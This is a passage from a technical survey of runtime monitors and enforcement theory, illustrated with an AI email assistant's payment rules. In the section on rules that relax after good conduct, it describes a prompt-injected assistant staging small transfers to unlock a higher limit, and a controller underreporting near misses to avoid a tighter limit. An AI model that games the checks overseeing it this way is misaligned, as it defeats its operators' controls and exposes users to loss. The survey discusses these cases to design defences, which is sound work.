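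This result no longer holds if the rule changes slightly. Suppose each payment needs a separate confirmation, and the assistant always makes the next payment before it confirms the previous one. It pays A, pays B, confirms A, pays C, confirms B, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment there is always at least one still unconfirmed. The monitor would hold the entire run forever, even though the run complies with the rule. Ligatti and colleagues found the same problem with the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Two resources are enough to cause it.

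The monitor can avoid this if the order of unrelated events doesn't matter. It can then hold the payment to A until the confirmation for A arrives and release the two together, whatever is happening with B. The 2003 report permits such reordering through an equivalence relation that defines in advance which sequences have the same meaning. For example, opening two files in either order might be equivalent, as might closing a file once or twice. Whoever sets up the monitor has to choose this relation. If a payment to A could empty the account from which the assistant pays B, the two payments are not independent and the monitor should not swap them.

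A monitor that holds actions back can also enforce a revised policy on the actions it is still holding. Suppose the assistant has requested a transfer of 400 euros and the monitor is holding it when the user lowers the daily cap from 500 to 300. A gate would already have let the transfer through. The edit automaton can still discard it, so the new cap can cover the whole day without making this transfer a violation. However, the assistant may already have acted as if the payment had gone through.

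### What the monitor must be able to postpone or fake

To hold an event back, the monitor has to simulate it so that the program continues as if it had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, in which the database records intended changes and makes them visible only once all of them together are valid. This works for databases because the changes stay inside the database until then, whereas an agent's tool calls often reach systems that the monitor does not control.

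They give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, examine what the program does with it, and then decide that the message should not have gone out, because no reply will come unless the recipient gets the message. Delay also changes the effect of some actions. For example, if a monitor holds back an order to buy shares at the current price, the price may have changed by the time it releases the order. The theory puts no limit on how long an event may wait, and monitors that must meet real deadlines need a separate analysis.

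The payment example has a similar problem in the row where the monitor holds an inbox search. If the assistant needs the search result to find the supplier's address, it cannot write the confirmation until the monitor releases the search, but the monitor holds the search until it receives the confirmation. The 2003 report recommends precise enforcement for interactive programs because they often need a return value before they can continue. Under precise enforcement, though, an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties.

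Ligatti and Reddy built this constraint into a new model in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010). Their mandatory-results automaton sits between the program and the system that carries out its actions. When the program requests an action, the automaton may send actions to that system and receive their results. It must then return a result to the program before it sees the program's next request. It can also alter results, so it could remove private appointments from a calendar listing before the assistant reads it.

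Under the payment rule, the monitor has two choices because it must return a result. It can send the payment to the bank and pass on the reply, but the payment then takes effect before anyone knows whether a confirmation will follow. Or it can hold back the payment and return an invented receipt. The assistant may copy the invented reference number into its confirmation or use it in a later call. The monitor would then have to find and correct each copy when it makes the payment. If the bank rejects the transfer, the assistant will have confirmed a payment that never happened.

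A gate over irreversible actions cannot enforce the payment rule because it must allow or refuse each payment without knowing whether a confirmation will follow. An edit automaton can wait to decide only because a payment on hold has not yet happened. If the payment must go out at once, the edit automaton must also decide without knowing whether a confirmation will follow.

Inserting events can help when a monitor cannot hold them back. Bauer and colleagues consider programs that signal the end of a run with a stop event. The monitor lets the payment through immediately and records that a confirmation from the assistant is still due. If the stop event arrives before the confirmation, the monitor sends the confirmation itself. For programs that never stop, the system can generate a timeout that counts as a stop event. An insertion automaton can enforce a policy this way if it can complete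 every unfinished run that a compliant continuation could still repair, and if no such run can end without warning.

Bauer and colleagues also describe a case in which the monitor cannot supply the missing event. Two parties agree to exchange signed documents, and one of them signs. The monitor cannot force the other party to sign and does not have the private key needed to sign for them. It can more easily write a payment confirmation than a signature, provided it knows the amount and the recipient. The monitor also has to keep running after the assistant crashes, so it should run in a separate process.

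### What the monitor may do to a run that breaks the policy

The standard definition, effective enforcement, requires a monitor to preserve the meaning of compliant runs, but it requires only that a violating input be turned into some compliant output. If the cap is 500 euros and the assistant tries to transfer 600, the monitor may drop the transfer, reduce it to 500 or end the run. The definition also lets the monitor send 50 euros to a stranger instead, since that transfer is under the cap.

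The monitor has wide freedom to choose its output only after a bad prefix. While the run could still comply, the monitor must keep its output consistent with every compliant continuation. Under the payment-and-confirmation rule alone, an unconfirmed payment can always be confirmed later, so a monitor that must leave compliant runs unchanged can release only an initial part of what the assistant has attempted. If the rules also include a cap, a transfer above it is a violation that no later action can fix, and the monitor may then output anything that complies.

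Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found the problem while attempting what they had expected to be an exercise. The journal version of the 2003 work contains an example automaton for a market, where a customer who takes apples must pay for them, and a theorem that gives a method for building an edit automaton for any suitable policy. Bielova and Massacci tried to use the theorem to show that the example automaton enforced its policy, and failed. They then used the method to build a second automaton and compared the outputs of the two.

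| Customer's attempted actions | Output of the example automaton | Output of the automaton built from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay for 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, take 2, pay for 2 | Nothing |
| Pay for 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2, browse | Browse, warning | Nothing |

The two automata produce equivalent outputs for the legal purchase, since the example treats both orders as equivalent, but their outputs differ on runs that break the policy. In the second row, the example automaton replaces the unpaid apple with a warning and allows the later purchase of two apples. The automaton built from the theorem releases only the longest compliant prefix of the input, which is empty here, so after one unpaid apple it outputs nothing for the rest of the run, even during purchases that would be legal by themselves.

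Part of the mismatch arises because the policy was originally described in English, without a formal test for which runs comply. Bielova and Massacci had to reconstruct a test and marked several cases as unclear, such as whether a customer may start a second payment before collecting the first apple. From their reading of the text, they also expected a third output for the second row, with the browsing kept between the warning and the purchase. But a formal policy would not have removed the difference, because the definition permits all of these outputs for a violating run.

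Bielova and Massacci then classified edit automata by how freely they change the input. A late automaton may delay events but always outputs a prefix of what the program attempted. An all-or-nothing automaton is a late automaton that, at each step, releases either everything it is holding or nothing. The theorem's construction produces only all-or-nothing automata, and these release events only when the entire input so far complies. The proof therefore covers a narrow subclass of edit automata, although engineers may want the wider class because it can issue warnings and repair mistakes.

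One response is to measure how much the monitor changes its input. Bauer and colleagues had already proposed a comparison of this kind in 2002. When two monitors accept the same runs, it gives the higher rank to the one with the smaller average edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the input into the output. The comparison doesn't disqualify any monitor.

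In *Predictability of Enforcement* (2011), Bielova and Massacci proposed a further requirement that resembles continuity in calculus. If an input is close to a compliant run, the output should be close to that run too. Suppose the assistant makes forty permitted transfers in a day and one excessive transfer near the start. A monitor that drops only the excessive transfer stays close to the run the user wanted, while one that releases only the longest compliant prefix loses nearly all of the permitted transfers.

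In *Corrective Enforcement* (2012), Khoury and Tawbi instead rank runs by how much desirable behaviour they contain, and require the monitor to preserve the valid parts of a run while it corrects the rest. For example, a ranking for the market might count completed purchases, so that a monitor could not remove a legal purchase to deal with an apple that has not been paid for.

Both proposals rule out absurd corrections, but someone has to choose the distance or the ranking. Plain edit distance treats losing a 5-euro transfer the same as losing a 5,000-euro transfer. Designers of shields, which replace a learning agent's unsafe actions, also have to decide which replacement is best. When an agent's rules change during the run, a new rule about what to block therefore also needs to specify what the monitor should do instead.

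### What finite-state edit automata lose

The edit automata in these proofs may have infinitely many states. The theorem's construction uses infinitely many because each state records every event so far and which events are on hold. Real monitors have limited memory, which matters more for edit automata than for monitors that never hold events back.

Two states are enough to recognise whether a run satisfies the payment rule, since the only thing to track is whether any payment is waiting for a confirmation. Enforcing the rule takes far more, because when the confirmation arrives the monitor has to reproduce the exact sequence of actions that followed the payment. If the assistant performs ten searches after a payment, each of either the inbox or the calendar, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so the monitor needs at least 1,024 states. The assistant may perform any number of searches before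 it confirms, so no finite number of states is enough.

A finite-state safety property does not cause this difficulty if the monitor can prevent every event, because the monitor releases each permitted event immediately and stores only the state of the automaton that recognises violations. Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte (2009) characterised the policies that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce. These policies form a subclass of those that finite automata can recognise, and an algorithm can decide whether a given policy recognised by a finite automaton belongs to the subclass.

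Limiting the number of events on hold changes the policy. If the monitor has room for ten events and ends the run when it needs more, it enforces a stricter rule than "confirm eventually", because the assistant must confirm before the storage is full. The monitor therefore interrupts a compliant assistant that takes longer. It can save memory without this side effect by letting the searches through and holding only the payments, provided that searching before the payment takes effect counts as equivalent to searching afterward. It then needs room only for the unconfirmed payments, although their number must also be limited.

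## Proofs about rules that depend on the history of actions

A gate with fixed rules can enforce anything that a gate whose rules change with an agent's history can enforce, if an algorithm can compute each change from that history and the change determines only which actions may come next. This result can fail when a revision adds a rule about the whole run, because the run may have broken that rule before it took effect.

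### One fixed policy that contains all its revisions

The argument that follows is a derivation from the definitions and theorems above, not a theorem quoted from a paper. Let u be a revision rule that takes a finite history h and returns u(h), the set of events it allows next. An algorithm must be able to determine, for any history and any event, whether the event is in that set. Suppose for now that the monitor can prevent every event. A run e₁, e₂, e₃, … complies if u allowed each event at the moment it happened:

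e₁ ∈ u(ε), e₂ ∈ u(e₁), e₃ ∈ u(e₁e₂), and so on,

where ε is the empty history. Let P be the set of all runs that comply in this sense. The allowed actions may change at every step, but P never changes.

For example, the email assistant might be allowed to transfer up to 200 euros at a time for its first five transfers, and up to 50 euros at a time after that. A transfer of 150 euros would then be allowed as the fifth transfer but not as the sixth. The set of runs that obey this rule is fixed, even though the limit changes during a run.

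P meets the three conditions that Schneider derived for monitors that can only stop a run:

1. P judges each run alone, because the test applies u only to prefixes of that run.
2. Violations persist. If u did not allow the sixth event after the first five, no later event can alter those six, so every continuation fails the same test.
3. Violations appear in finite time, because a run fails only if some particular event fails, and the prefix that ends with this event already contains the failure.

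P is therefore a safety property. It also meets the stronger conditions of Basin and colleagues, which guarantee that a monitor exists. The empty history complies because it has no events to check. Any finite history that complies is a compliant run, since the system may stop there, and an algorithm can check its events one by one. Every violation ends in a controllable event by assumption. Ray's theorem covers only endless runs, so applying it here requires assuming that u always allows at least one event. Otherwise a compliant history could lead to a point where u allows no event, and the gate would have to predict which events u would later allow to avoid it.

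The construction also works in reverse. Given a fixed safety property that a gate can enforce, let u(h) contain every event that can follow h without completing a bad prefix. The runs that obey this u are exactly the runs that the fixed policy permits. Revision rules of this kind therefore describe the same class as fixed policies, so revision adds no enforcement power.

In particular, no revision rule lets a gate enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed". A rule could withdraw the right to pay after each payment and restore it after the confirmation, but the assistant could still make one payment and never confirm it. This rule enforces a different policy, "make no payment while another is unconfirmed", which is a safety property.

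Schneider's access-control automaton fits the same pattern. Replaying the history gives the current table of rights, and u allows the operations that the table permits. The monitor stores the table instead of the history.

A monitor may treat two histories as the same only if u returns the same answers after both and after every continuation they could share. The five-transfer rule needs only a count from zero to five, so six states are enough. A rule that depends on actions further in the past may need many more.

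If a language model with fixed settings computes u, the derivation guarantees only that each action obeyed the rules the model had produced by then, even if those rules were bad.

### When the monitor cannot prevent every event

A gate can observe but not prevent some events, such as a clock tick or a bank's refusal. It can enforce the revision rule u if and only if, after every compliant history, u allows every such observable-only event that could happen next.

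If the condition holds, the first violation in any run must be a controllable event, which the gate can block. If the condition fails, some compliant history can continue with an observable-only event that u doesn't allow. Adding that event to the history gives a violating run with no shorter bad prefix. The monitor can't prevent that event, so by the result of Basin and colleagues, no monitor can enforce the rule.

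For example, a gate can enforce a lower transfer limit after the bank refuses a transfer, but it cannot enforce a ban on a second refusal. A stricter rule that forbids all transfers after the first refusal would prevent a second refusal, if no earlier transfer is still pending.

### Three readings of a lowered payment cap

So far u has returned only the set of events allowed next. Operators more often write policies about whole runs, such as "no recipient gets more than 300 euros in a day". In the earlier example, the user lowers such a cap from 500 to 300 euros at noon, after one recipient has received 400. The new cap can then be read in three ways.

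| Reading of the new cap | State at noon | Further payments allowed to this recipient | Largest total for the day | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It covers the whole day | Already broken | No later action can repair the run | Not applicable | No |
| It covers payments after noon, with a fresh count | Intact | Up to 300 euros | 700 euros | Yes |
| It covers payments after noon, and the morning's count stands | Intact | None | 400 euros | Yes |

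The fresh count is easy to implement, since the operator only has to start a new monitor at noon, but it permits more than the old cap did. Repeated revisions make this worse. If the user lowers the cap from 500 to 300, then to 200, then to 100, and the assistant uses up each allowance before the next change, the recipient gets 1,100 euros, compared with at most 500 if the user had never lowered the cap.

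Keeping the count avoids this. If only 200 euros had gone out by noon, the kept count and the reading that covers the whole day would both permit another 100. The fresh count would permit another 300, for a total of 500. The first two readings always agree on the cap while the history still satisfies the new policy.

If the count of earlier payments is kept when the cap is revised, a set of permitted traces is not enough to determine which actions to allow. Suppose the daily cap per recipient is lowered to 300 euros at noon, after the agent has already paid one recipient 400 euros. No continuation of the day can satisfy the new cap, so an inbox search violates it as much as another payment does. The operator therefore has to supply a test for each new action. One gate might block a payment if the recipient's total would then exceed the cap. Another might block any action if a recipient's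 total would then exceed the cap. Under a fixed cap the two gates behave identically, because no total ever exceeds the cap. After the noon revision, the first gate blocks only payments to this recipient, while the second also blocks every search and email.

If the latest policy always judges the entire run, a revision can also undo an earlier violation. Suppose the user restores the cap of 500 at one o'clock. The run fails at noon and passes an hour later, although nobody has taken any money back. Violations no longer persist, so the combined policy is not a safety property. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, require that a monitor never switch between reporting compliance and reporting a violation, because otherwise its user cannot rely on the report. A monitor that reported a violation at noon and compliance at one o'clock would break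 this requirement.

### Which outside revisions a gate can still enforce

When a person imposes the revision, the derivation still applies if each possible revision counts as an event in the trace. The function u then looks up the most recent revision and applies its test to the next action. Since a revision from outside is normally an observable-only event, u has to allow it after every compliant history. Three requirements follow:

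- The arrival of the revision must not itself complete a violation. Both readings that judge only later payments meet this requirement. The reading that covers the whole day meets it only if no possible revision can ever find the history already in breach.
- The new rule must allow every observable-only event that could come next. A lower speed limit for the delivery robot, for example, must leave time for braking, or the next speed reading will break it.
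- An algorithm must be able to apply the new test to the history, and a working monitor must also have stored the facts that the test needs.

A revised rule that meets these requirements is enforceable, but the revision may still leave the agent unable to fulfill obligations it had before the change.

An operator who wants the new cap to cover the whole day can send revisions through the monitor. The revision then becomes a controllable event, and the monitor can refuse a cap of 300 euros while the day's total is 400. But refusing makes little sense when the operator has asked for more caution, because the old cap would still permit another 100 euros. The monitor could instead set the cap to the larger of the requested amount and the amount already spent. Here that is 400 euros, which stops further payments, as the kept count does.

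The gate could also prepare for the revision by enforcing a cap of 300 from the morning. This would be sound, but on a day without a revision it would block payments that comply with the cap of 500. If the user might lower the cap to zero at any time, the gate would have to block every payment from the start.

Basin and colleagues define enforceability relative to the set of traces that can occur, which suggests another solution. If the interface for changing rules rejects caps below the amount already spent, the traces that made the whole-day reading unenforceable cannot occur. That reading is then enforceable without a more powerful gate.

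### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms were using rules of this type before computer scientists formalised them. A market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. This restriction is called a Chinese Wall, and Brewer and Nash modelled it mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). In the United Kingdom, the Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the force of law.

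The model groups files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a file if it belongs to a company whose files the analyst has already opened, or to a class in which the analyst has opened nothing. A new analyst can therefore start with either of two oil companies. After opening a file from Oil Company-A, the analyst can no longer open files from Oil Company-B but can still open a bank's files.

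The monitor keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each file. Each cell starts as false and becomes true when that analyst opens that file. In the notation above, u reads the table and returns the files that the analyst may open next. Brewer and Nash prove that each analyst can reach the files of at most one company in each class.

They also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. In practice it may need more, because the analysts choose freely. In one example, five analysts cover five different car makers but all choose Oil Company-A, so nobody is left to open the files of Oil Company-B. No analyst has broken the rule, because the policy is a safety property and does not require that every client be served.

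Information can still travel between competitors through a third company when each analyst's access is limited. Suppose one analyst can access the files of Oil Company-A and a bank, and another can access those of Oil Company-B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company-A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files. They exempt data that the firm has disguised so that nobody can identify the company.

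Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found this writing rule very restrictive because a user could write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. He relaxed the rule and made the conflict relation change as the system runs, so that new walls block the indirect flows. This is again a revision rule, and it changes both which files a user may open and which companies count as competitors.

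Brewer and Nash also describe a revision from outside. An analyst falls ill, and managers want a colleague to take over a client. Changing the colleague's permissions is safe only if the record shows that he hasn't read a competitor's files. Brewer and Nash compared their model with Bell-LaPadula, a military model that decides access from security labels on users and files, and found that it could not settle whether he had. Its labels show what he was permitted to read, not what he did read, so a revision that depends on past actions needs more than a record of permissions.

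### History-based access control for code

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) applied the idea to programs that combine code of different origins. Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime protected such programs by inspecting the call stack, the list of pieces of code that have started but not finished. A request received only the rights held by every piece of code on the stack, unless trusted code had explicitly added more.

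Code that has finished is no longer on the stack, and attackers can exploit this. Suppose a trusted program gets the name of a temporary file from an untrusted plug-in and then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the path of the password file instead. By the time the program tries to delete the file, the plug-in has finished, so the stack inspection finds only trusted code and permits the deletion.

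Abadi and Fournet instead keep a set of current rights for the whole execution. Each piece of code has a fixed set of static rights, usually based on its origin. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates the current rights:

current rights ← current rights ∩ static rights of the code.

The plug-in has no right to delete files, so the program has no such right after the plug-in runs, and the deletion fails. The current rights summarize the history and determine u. Because the order of intersections makes no difference, this basic version needs to track only which pieces of code have run. The monitor that Fong studied, which does not record order or repetition, could enforce it.

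According to Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, a method that only ever removes rights is safe but may stop authorised code from running. For example, a trusted editor that has called an untrusted spelling checker could no longer save the user's document. Abadi and Fournet therefore let trusted code restore rights explicitly. It can run untrusted code, check the result and then restore the lost rights, or it can raise the rights for one block of code and lower them again afterward. The timing matters, because rights restored before the next untrusted call are lost again when that call runs.

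Restoration cannot give code more than its own static rights, and the security policy can prevent untrusted code from restoring any rights or mark some rights as impossible to restore. Abadi and Fournet use rights that cannot be restored to build a small Chinese Wall. A program starts with the right to run code from either of two competing contractors, and running one contractor's code permanently removes the right to run the other's.

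Deeds, an earlier system for Java, based its decisions on a program's past requests for access. Acharya and Edjlali (1997) write in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* that Deeds policies could change while the programs they controlled were still running. As with the payment cap, whoever adds a rule against using the network after reading certain files has to specify whether it counts files that the program read before the update.

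### Rewriting the policy after each event

A monitor can also keep track of the past by replacing the policy after each event with one that contains only what remains to be checked. Under a daily cap of 500 euros, a payment of 400 euros changes "at most 500 euros today" to "at most 100 euros more today".

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed such a procedure for privacy law. It takes a log and a policy written as a logical formula, checks as much as the log can settle, and returns the remaining formula. They prove three properties:

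- The procedure always finishes.
- Every extension of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the remaining formula.
- The remaining formula contains only basic statements that the log cannot yet settle.

One of their policies lets a hospital send out a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. Suppose the log shows that the recipient is the patient's doctor and that the patient never consented. The procedure removes those two conditions, and a person only has to decide whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. If the log shows that the patient consented, nothing is left to check.

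Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on sending information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health-records law. They estimated that the procedure could settle every basic statement automatically in 17 clauses and at least 80 percent of them in another 24. They designed it for audits after the fact, but it can also run as a monitor at each event if the policy involves no human judgment or future duties and all relevant past logs are available.

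The policy stays the same even though the formula changes after every event, because the second property guarantees that the original formula and the remaining one give the same verdict on every possible future. This is another form of the reduction, since all the apparent revisions belong to one fixed policy.

Revising the policy itself can require facts that the rewriting has removed. Suppose the remaining formula is "at most 100 euros more". A monitor that also stores the old cap of 500 euros can calculate that 400 euros have been spent, and so can apply a lower cap. But it can't apply a new limit of three payments a day, because the 400 euros could have been one payment or eight. The monitor would have to check the full log, if someone has kept it.

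Rewriting doesn't always save memory. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach compared it with a monitor built from automata and found the automata more efficient in practice. They also describe formulas for which any monitor must grow with the length of the trace.

### Rules that relax after good conduct

The reduction treats the history as given, but an agent produces much of its own history. Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 100 euros at a time, and the limit rises to 1,000 after twenty confirmed transfers without a complaint. An attacker who controls the assistant through a planted instruction can have it send one euro to the user's savings account twenty times and confirm each transfer. The attacker can then have it send 1,000 euros to the attacker's own account.

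The gate has worked correctly throughout. Every transfer was within the limit when the assistant made it, so the run belongs to the fixed policy, and a transparent gate must let it through. The soundness proof does not protect against the attack, because the policy permits it. For an agent that plans ahead, the effective limit on a single transfer is the highest one that u returns after any history the agent can bring about. In this example that is 1,000 euros, which the assistant can reach by first making twenty small transfers that leave the money with the user.

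A rule that can only remove permissions doesn't have this weakness. Under the Chinese Wall policy, an analyst's choices determine which files become unavailable, but no sequence of choices opens a file that was closed at the start. But the agent can still avoid the events that would tighten the rule. If a robot's speed limit falls after near misses and the robot's own controller decides what counts as a near miss, the controller can keep the limit high by reporting none.

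The record may also omit blocked actions, which can be the most telling evidence. Ray's gates decide from the actions that took effect, so an assistant that attempted fifty forbidden transfers has the same history as one that attempted none, and both would get the higher limit. The monitor can correct this by recording each blocked attempt as an event, which u can then count against the agent.

Ray shows that runs recorded without a gate need not reveal the best balance between safety and usefulness that a gate could achieve, because blocking changes what the agent proposes next. An operator who relaxes a rule has the reverse problem, because even a complete record made under the stricter rule is little evidence of how the agent will act under the looser one. The twenty good transfers all took place under a limit of 100 euros, when an attempt to send 1,000 could not have succeeded.

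Staging good conduct to get a higher limit is harder if the increase requires evidence that the agent cannot produce alone. The limit might rise only after a person has reviewed the transfers, or only for recipients whom the user has approved. Progent similarly holds expansions of an agent's permissions for approval. A fixed ceiling gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on judging the record correctly. Abadi and Fournet's static rights are such a ceiling, because code can never regain rights beyond them. If u never allows a transfer above 300 euros after any history, the gate blocks every larger transfer, whether the agent's good conduct was real or staged.

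## Proofs about changing the policy of a running system

A gate may be unable to apply a revised policy, even one that is enforceable in principle, because the monitor may not have stored the facts that the new policy needs. The system may also have unmet obligations under the old policy, such as confirming a payment it has already made. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, the missing facts in work on monitors and the unmet obligations in work on programs that control machines.

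### When a monitor's stored state is enough

The simplest way to change a policy is to stop the old monitor, start a new one and feed it the log from the beginning. This works only if someone has kept enough of the log, and it can take a long time on a system that has run for years. Hublet and colleagues therefore ask when the new monitor can start from the old monitor's stored state alone.

They write policies in past-time metric temporal logic, which describes the past with two operators, "previous" and "since", that can carry time limits. The rule that a registry must notify people within 30 days of an action becomes

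not (no notification *since* an action more than 30 days ago).

In other words, no action from more than 30 days ago is still without a later notification.

Most practical monitors for such logics split the formula into its parts and keep a small state for each part that depends on the past. At each event, they evaluate the smallest parts first and use the results to evaluate the larger ones. Hublet and colleagues call these monitors treelike. In the registry's rule, only "since" needs memory. The monitor in the paper stores the current time and the time of the earliest action not yet followed by a notification. If the registry acts on days 0 and 10, the stored action time is day 0. A notification on day 12 clears it, because one notification covers both actions under this formula.

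Two histories are indistinguishable to a monitor if every part of the monitor would give the same results after either one, whatever events follow. Hublet and colleagues prove that a treelike monitor can change from policy φ₁ to policy φ₂ if and only if every two histories that are indistinguishable under φ₁ are also indistinguishable under φ₂. The old monitor's state must therefore distinguish every pair of histories that the new policy distinguishes.

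The condition is necessary because the conversion's only input is the old state. If two histories lead to equivalent old states, the conversion must give equivalent new states for both, and at least one of them will be wrong if the new policy treats the histories differently. The condition is also sufficient, because the conversion can use any history that leads to the current old state and return the state that the new monitor would reach on it. The actual history may be different, but the new policy treats both histories the same way.

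Cutting the registry's deadline from 30 days to 15 passes this test. A monitor needs the exact age of the oldest open action only until that action is past the deadline, so the 30-day monitor already has everything the 15-day rule requires. For example, if the oldest open action is 9 days old, the new monitor allows 6 more days.

Three other changes fail the test. For each, the table gives two histories that the old monitor need not tell apart.

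| Change of policy | Two histories that look the same under the old policy | How the new policy separates them |
|---|---|---|
| From no rule at all to a 30-day deadline | An action 20 days ago with no notification, or no action at all | After 11 more days without a notification, only the first violates the rule |
| From "notify within 30 days of each action" to "after each notification, send another within 30 days" | A notification 30 days ago, or no notification; no actions in either case | After one more day without a notification, only the first violates the rule |
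| From a 15-day deadline to a 30-day deadline | An open action that is 20 days old, or one that is 25 days old | After 7 more days without a notification, only the second violates the rule |

The second row shows that a monitor may observe an event without storing enough about it. The old monitor reads every notification, but it does not need to record the date when no action is open.

Hublet and colleagues work through the shorter deadline, and their condition also applies to the longer one in the last row. Lengthening the deadline fails the condition only because of notifications that are already overdue, since the condition must hold for every history, including those that broke the old policy. If no notifications in the registry are overdue, the oldest open action is at most 15 days old, so the monitor has that action's exact age and can keep counting to 30.

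The monitor that the paper describes could also handle the overdue cases, because it stores the exact time of the oldest open action whatever the deadline is. The theorem does not use this information because enforcing the 15-day rule does not require it, and a monitor that stored only what it needed would discard it. An operator who may want to relax a deadline later can avoid the problem by requiring the monitor to store exact times.

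### How the wording of a rule affects later changes

Two rules with the same meaning can leave different information in a treelike monitor. Suppose an agent may proceed only if the user or an administrator has approved the task. If an engineer writes this as "the user has approved at some time, or an administrator has approved at some time", the monitor keeps a separate state for each half. It keeps only one state if the engineer writes "at some time, the user or an administrator approved". If the operator later decides that only the user's approval counts, the second monitor can't switch to the new rule as the first can, because its state doesn't show who approved.

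Monitors that are not treelike can lose information in another way. Suppose a policy combines a rule about approvals with a ban on deleting files. Once the agent deletes a file, the policy is permanently violated, so a monitor could save memory by storing only a "violated" state and no longer tracking approvals. If the operator then lifts the ban but keeps the rule about approvals, this monitor cannot continue. A treelike monitor can, because it has kept a state for each part of the policy.

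Deciding whether a treelike monitor can make a given change may take a great deal of computation. The worst case depends on how the policies refer to time:

- If they mention only the order of events, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough.
- If they measure time in whole units such as days, it is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed may grow exponentially.
- If times can be any real numbers, an algorithm still exists, but the problem is complete for a class called F with index ω^ω. The cost can grow faster than a tower of exponentials with as many levels as the policies have symbols.

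Deciding whether a policy change is possible is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can ever be true. The proof turns any formula φ into a policy change. Let A be an event that φ does not mention. The old policy requires that φ held at the previous step, and the new policy requires that φ and A both held then. If φ can never be true, every history violates both policies, so the change is trivially possible. If φ can be true, the change is impossible because the old monitor did not record whether A happened at the same step.

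The first two results still hold for monitors that need not be treelike. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide the problem for these monitors when times are real numbers.

The computation this takes depends on the length of the policies, not the log, so an operator can check a planned revision before it is needed. Simple changes such as the shorter deadline don't need the general algorithm. But the theorem only establishes that a conversion exists, and Hublet and colleagues leave computing it efficiently to future work. Their logic also has no amounts or sums, so it cannot express the email assistant's payment cap. They verified their definitions and main reductions in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but not the complexity results they took from earlier work.

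### Earlier methods for particular monitors

Before this general result, existing methods covered some policy changes in some tools. Hublet and colleagues cite a 2022 master's thesis by Simon Yuan on MonPoly, a monitor whose policies can also refer to data such as names. Yuan's algorithm is sound, so the changes it makes are correct, but incomplete, so it handles only some pairs of policies.

*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) uses passive monitors built from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Its example is a set of medical sensors worn by a patient. When a central hub requests data, the thermometer must reply within two seconds, and the pulse sensor must then reply within another two seconds. The monitor has one state for waiting on the thermometer and another for the pulse sensor.

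The paper defines five kinds of change by hand. An engineer can alter a deadline, replace one event with another, add a reply at the end of the chain, remove a reply, or split the chain so that the replies may come in any order. Each definition specifies what happens to the monitor's current state. For example, if staff remove the thermometer while the monitor is waiting for it, the monitor moves on to the pulse sensor. Restarting the monitor would lose the record of which sensors had already replied. In tests on small Arduino computers, changing the monitor in place was also more than five times faster than replacing and restarting it.

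These changes affect obligations that are already open. If the staff add a glucose sensor while the monitor is waiting for the pulse reading, the hub's earlier request now needs a glucose reading too. If they remove the thermometer, the same request no longer needs a temperature. Shortening a deadline can cause a violation at the moment of the change. Another engineer might want the old request to keep its old terms. The condition of Hublet and colleagues covers only whether the monitor can judge the whole history by the new policy, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice.

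### Obligations that outlive the old policy

*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) defines precisely what it means to keep old obligations. Synthesis automatically constructs a program from a logical specification of what the program must do. In live synthesis, the new program replaces one that is already running and takes on its unfinished obligations.

One of their examples is an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among several clients. Its specification requires it to grant every request eventually. Suppose a client makes a request and an update replaces the arbiter before it grants the request. Ordinary verification would check only what happens after the new program starts, so it would accept a replacement that leaves this client waiting forever.

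Another example is a satellite that relays data from two base stations on Mars. Each station sends a measurement and then waits for an instruction. If one station breaks, the satellite needs a new program, because the old one would wait indefinitely for that station's data. But engineers can't simply delete the broken station from the specification and restart, because the other station may still be waiting for its instruction.

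Finkbeiner and colleagues express the handover in LiveLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A LiveLTL specification has an old part and a new part. The new part applies only to events after the update. The old part applies to the whole run, but its "always" clauses stop creating obligations at the update.

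Suppose the arbiter receives requests at steps 3 and 8, the old program issues one grant at step 5, and the update happens after step 10. The new program must still grant the request from step 8. A request at step 12 needs a grant only if the new specification requires one. LiveLTL is no more expressive than ordinary LTL, since an engineer could write the history into the formula by hand, but it derives the obligations automatically.

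Every obligation that LiveLTL passes on can be met in finite time. Once the grant arrives, no later event can undo it. But "eventually grant" is a liveness property, which a gate cannot enforce, so the new program must issue the grant itself.

A monitor can still track unmet obligations. The paper describes an obligation monitor that engineers build together with the original program. After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be satisfied, much as Garg and colleagues did for audits, and then removes the parts that would create new obligations. For the arbiter's rule, it needs only two states, one in which a grant is due and one in which none is. In general, the number of states is fixed in advance, so the monitor's memory does not grow during the run.

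### Updates at a known point and updates at any time

Finkbeiner and colleagues call an update a finite-trace update if the history is known when it happens. The new program then has to meet only the obligations that this history created. If both Mars stations have just sent measurements, the satellite must send an instruction to each of them and a report to Earth. If only one station has, and nothing else is outstanding, the satellite only has to send that station an instruction.

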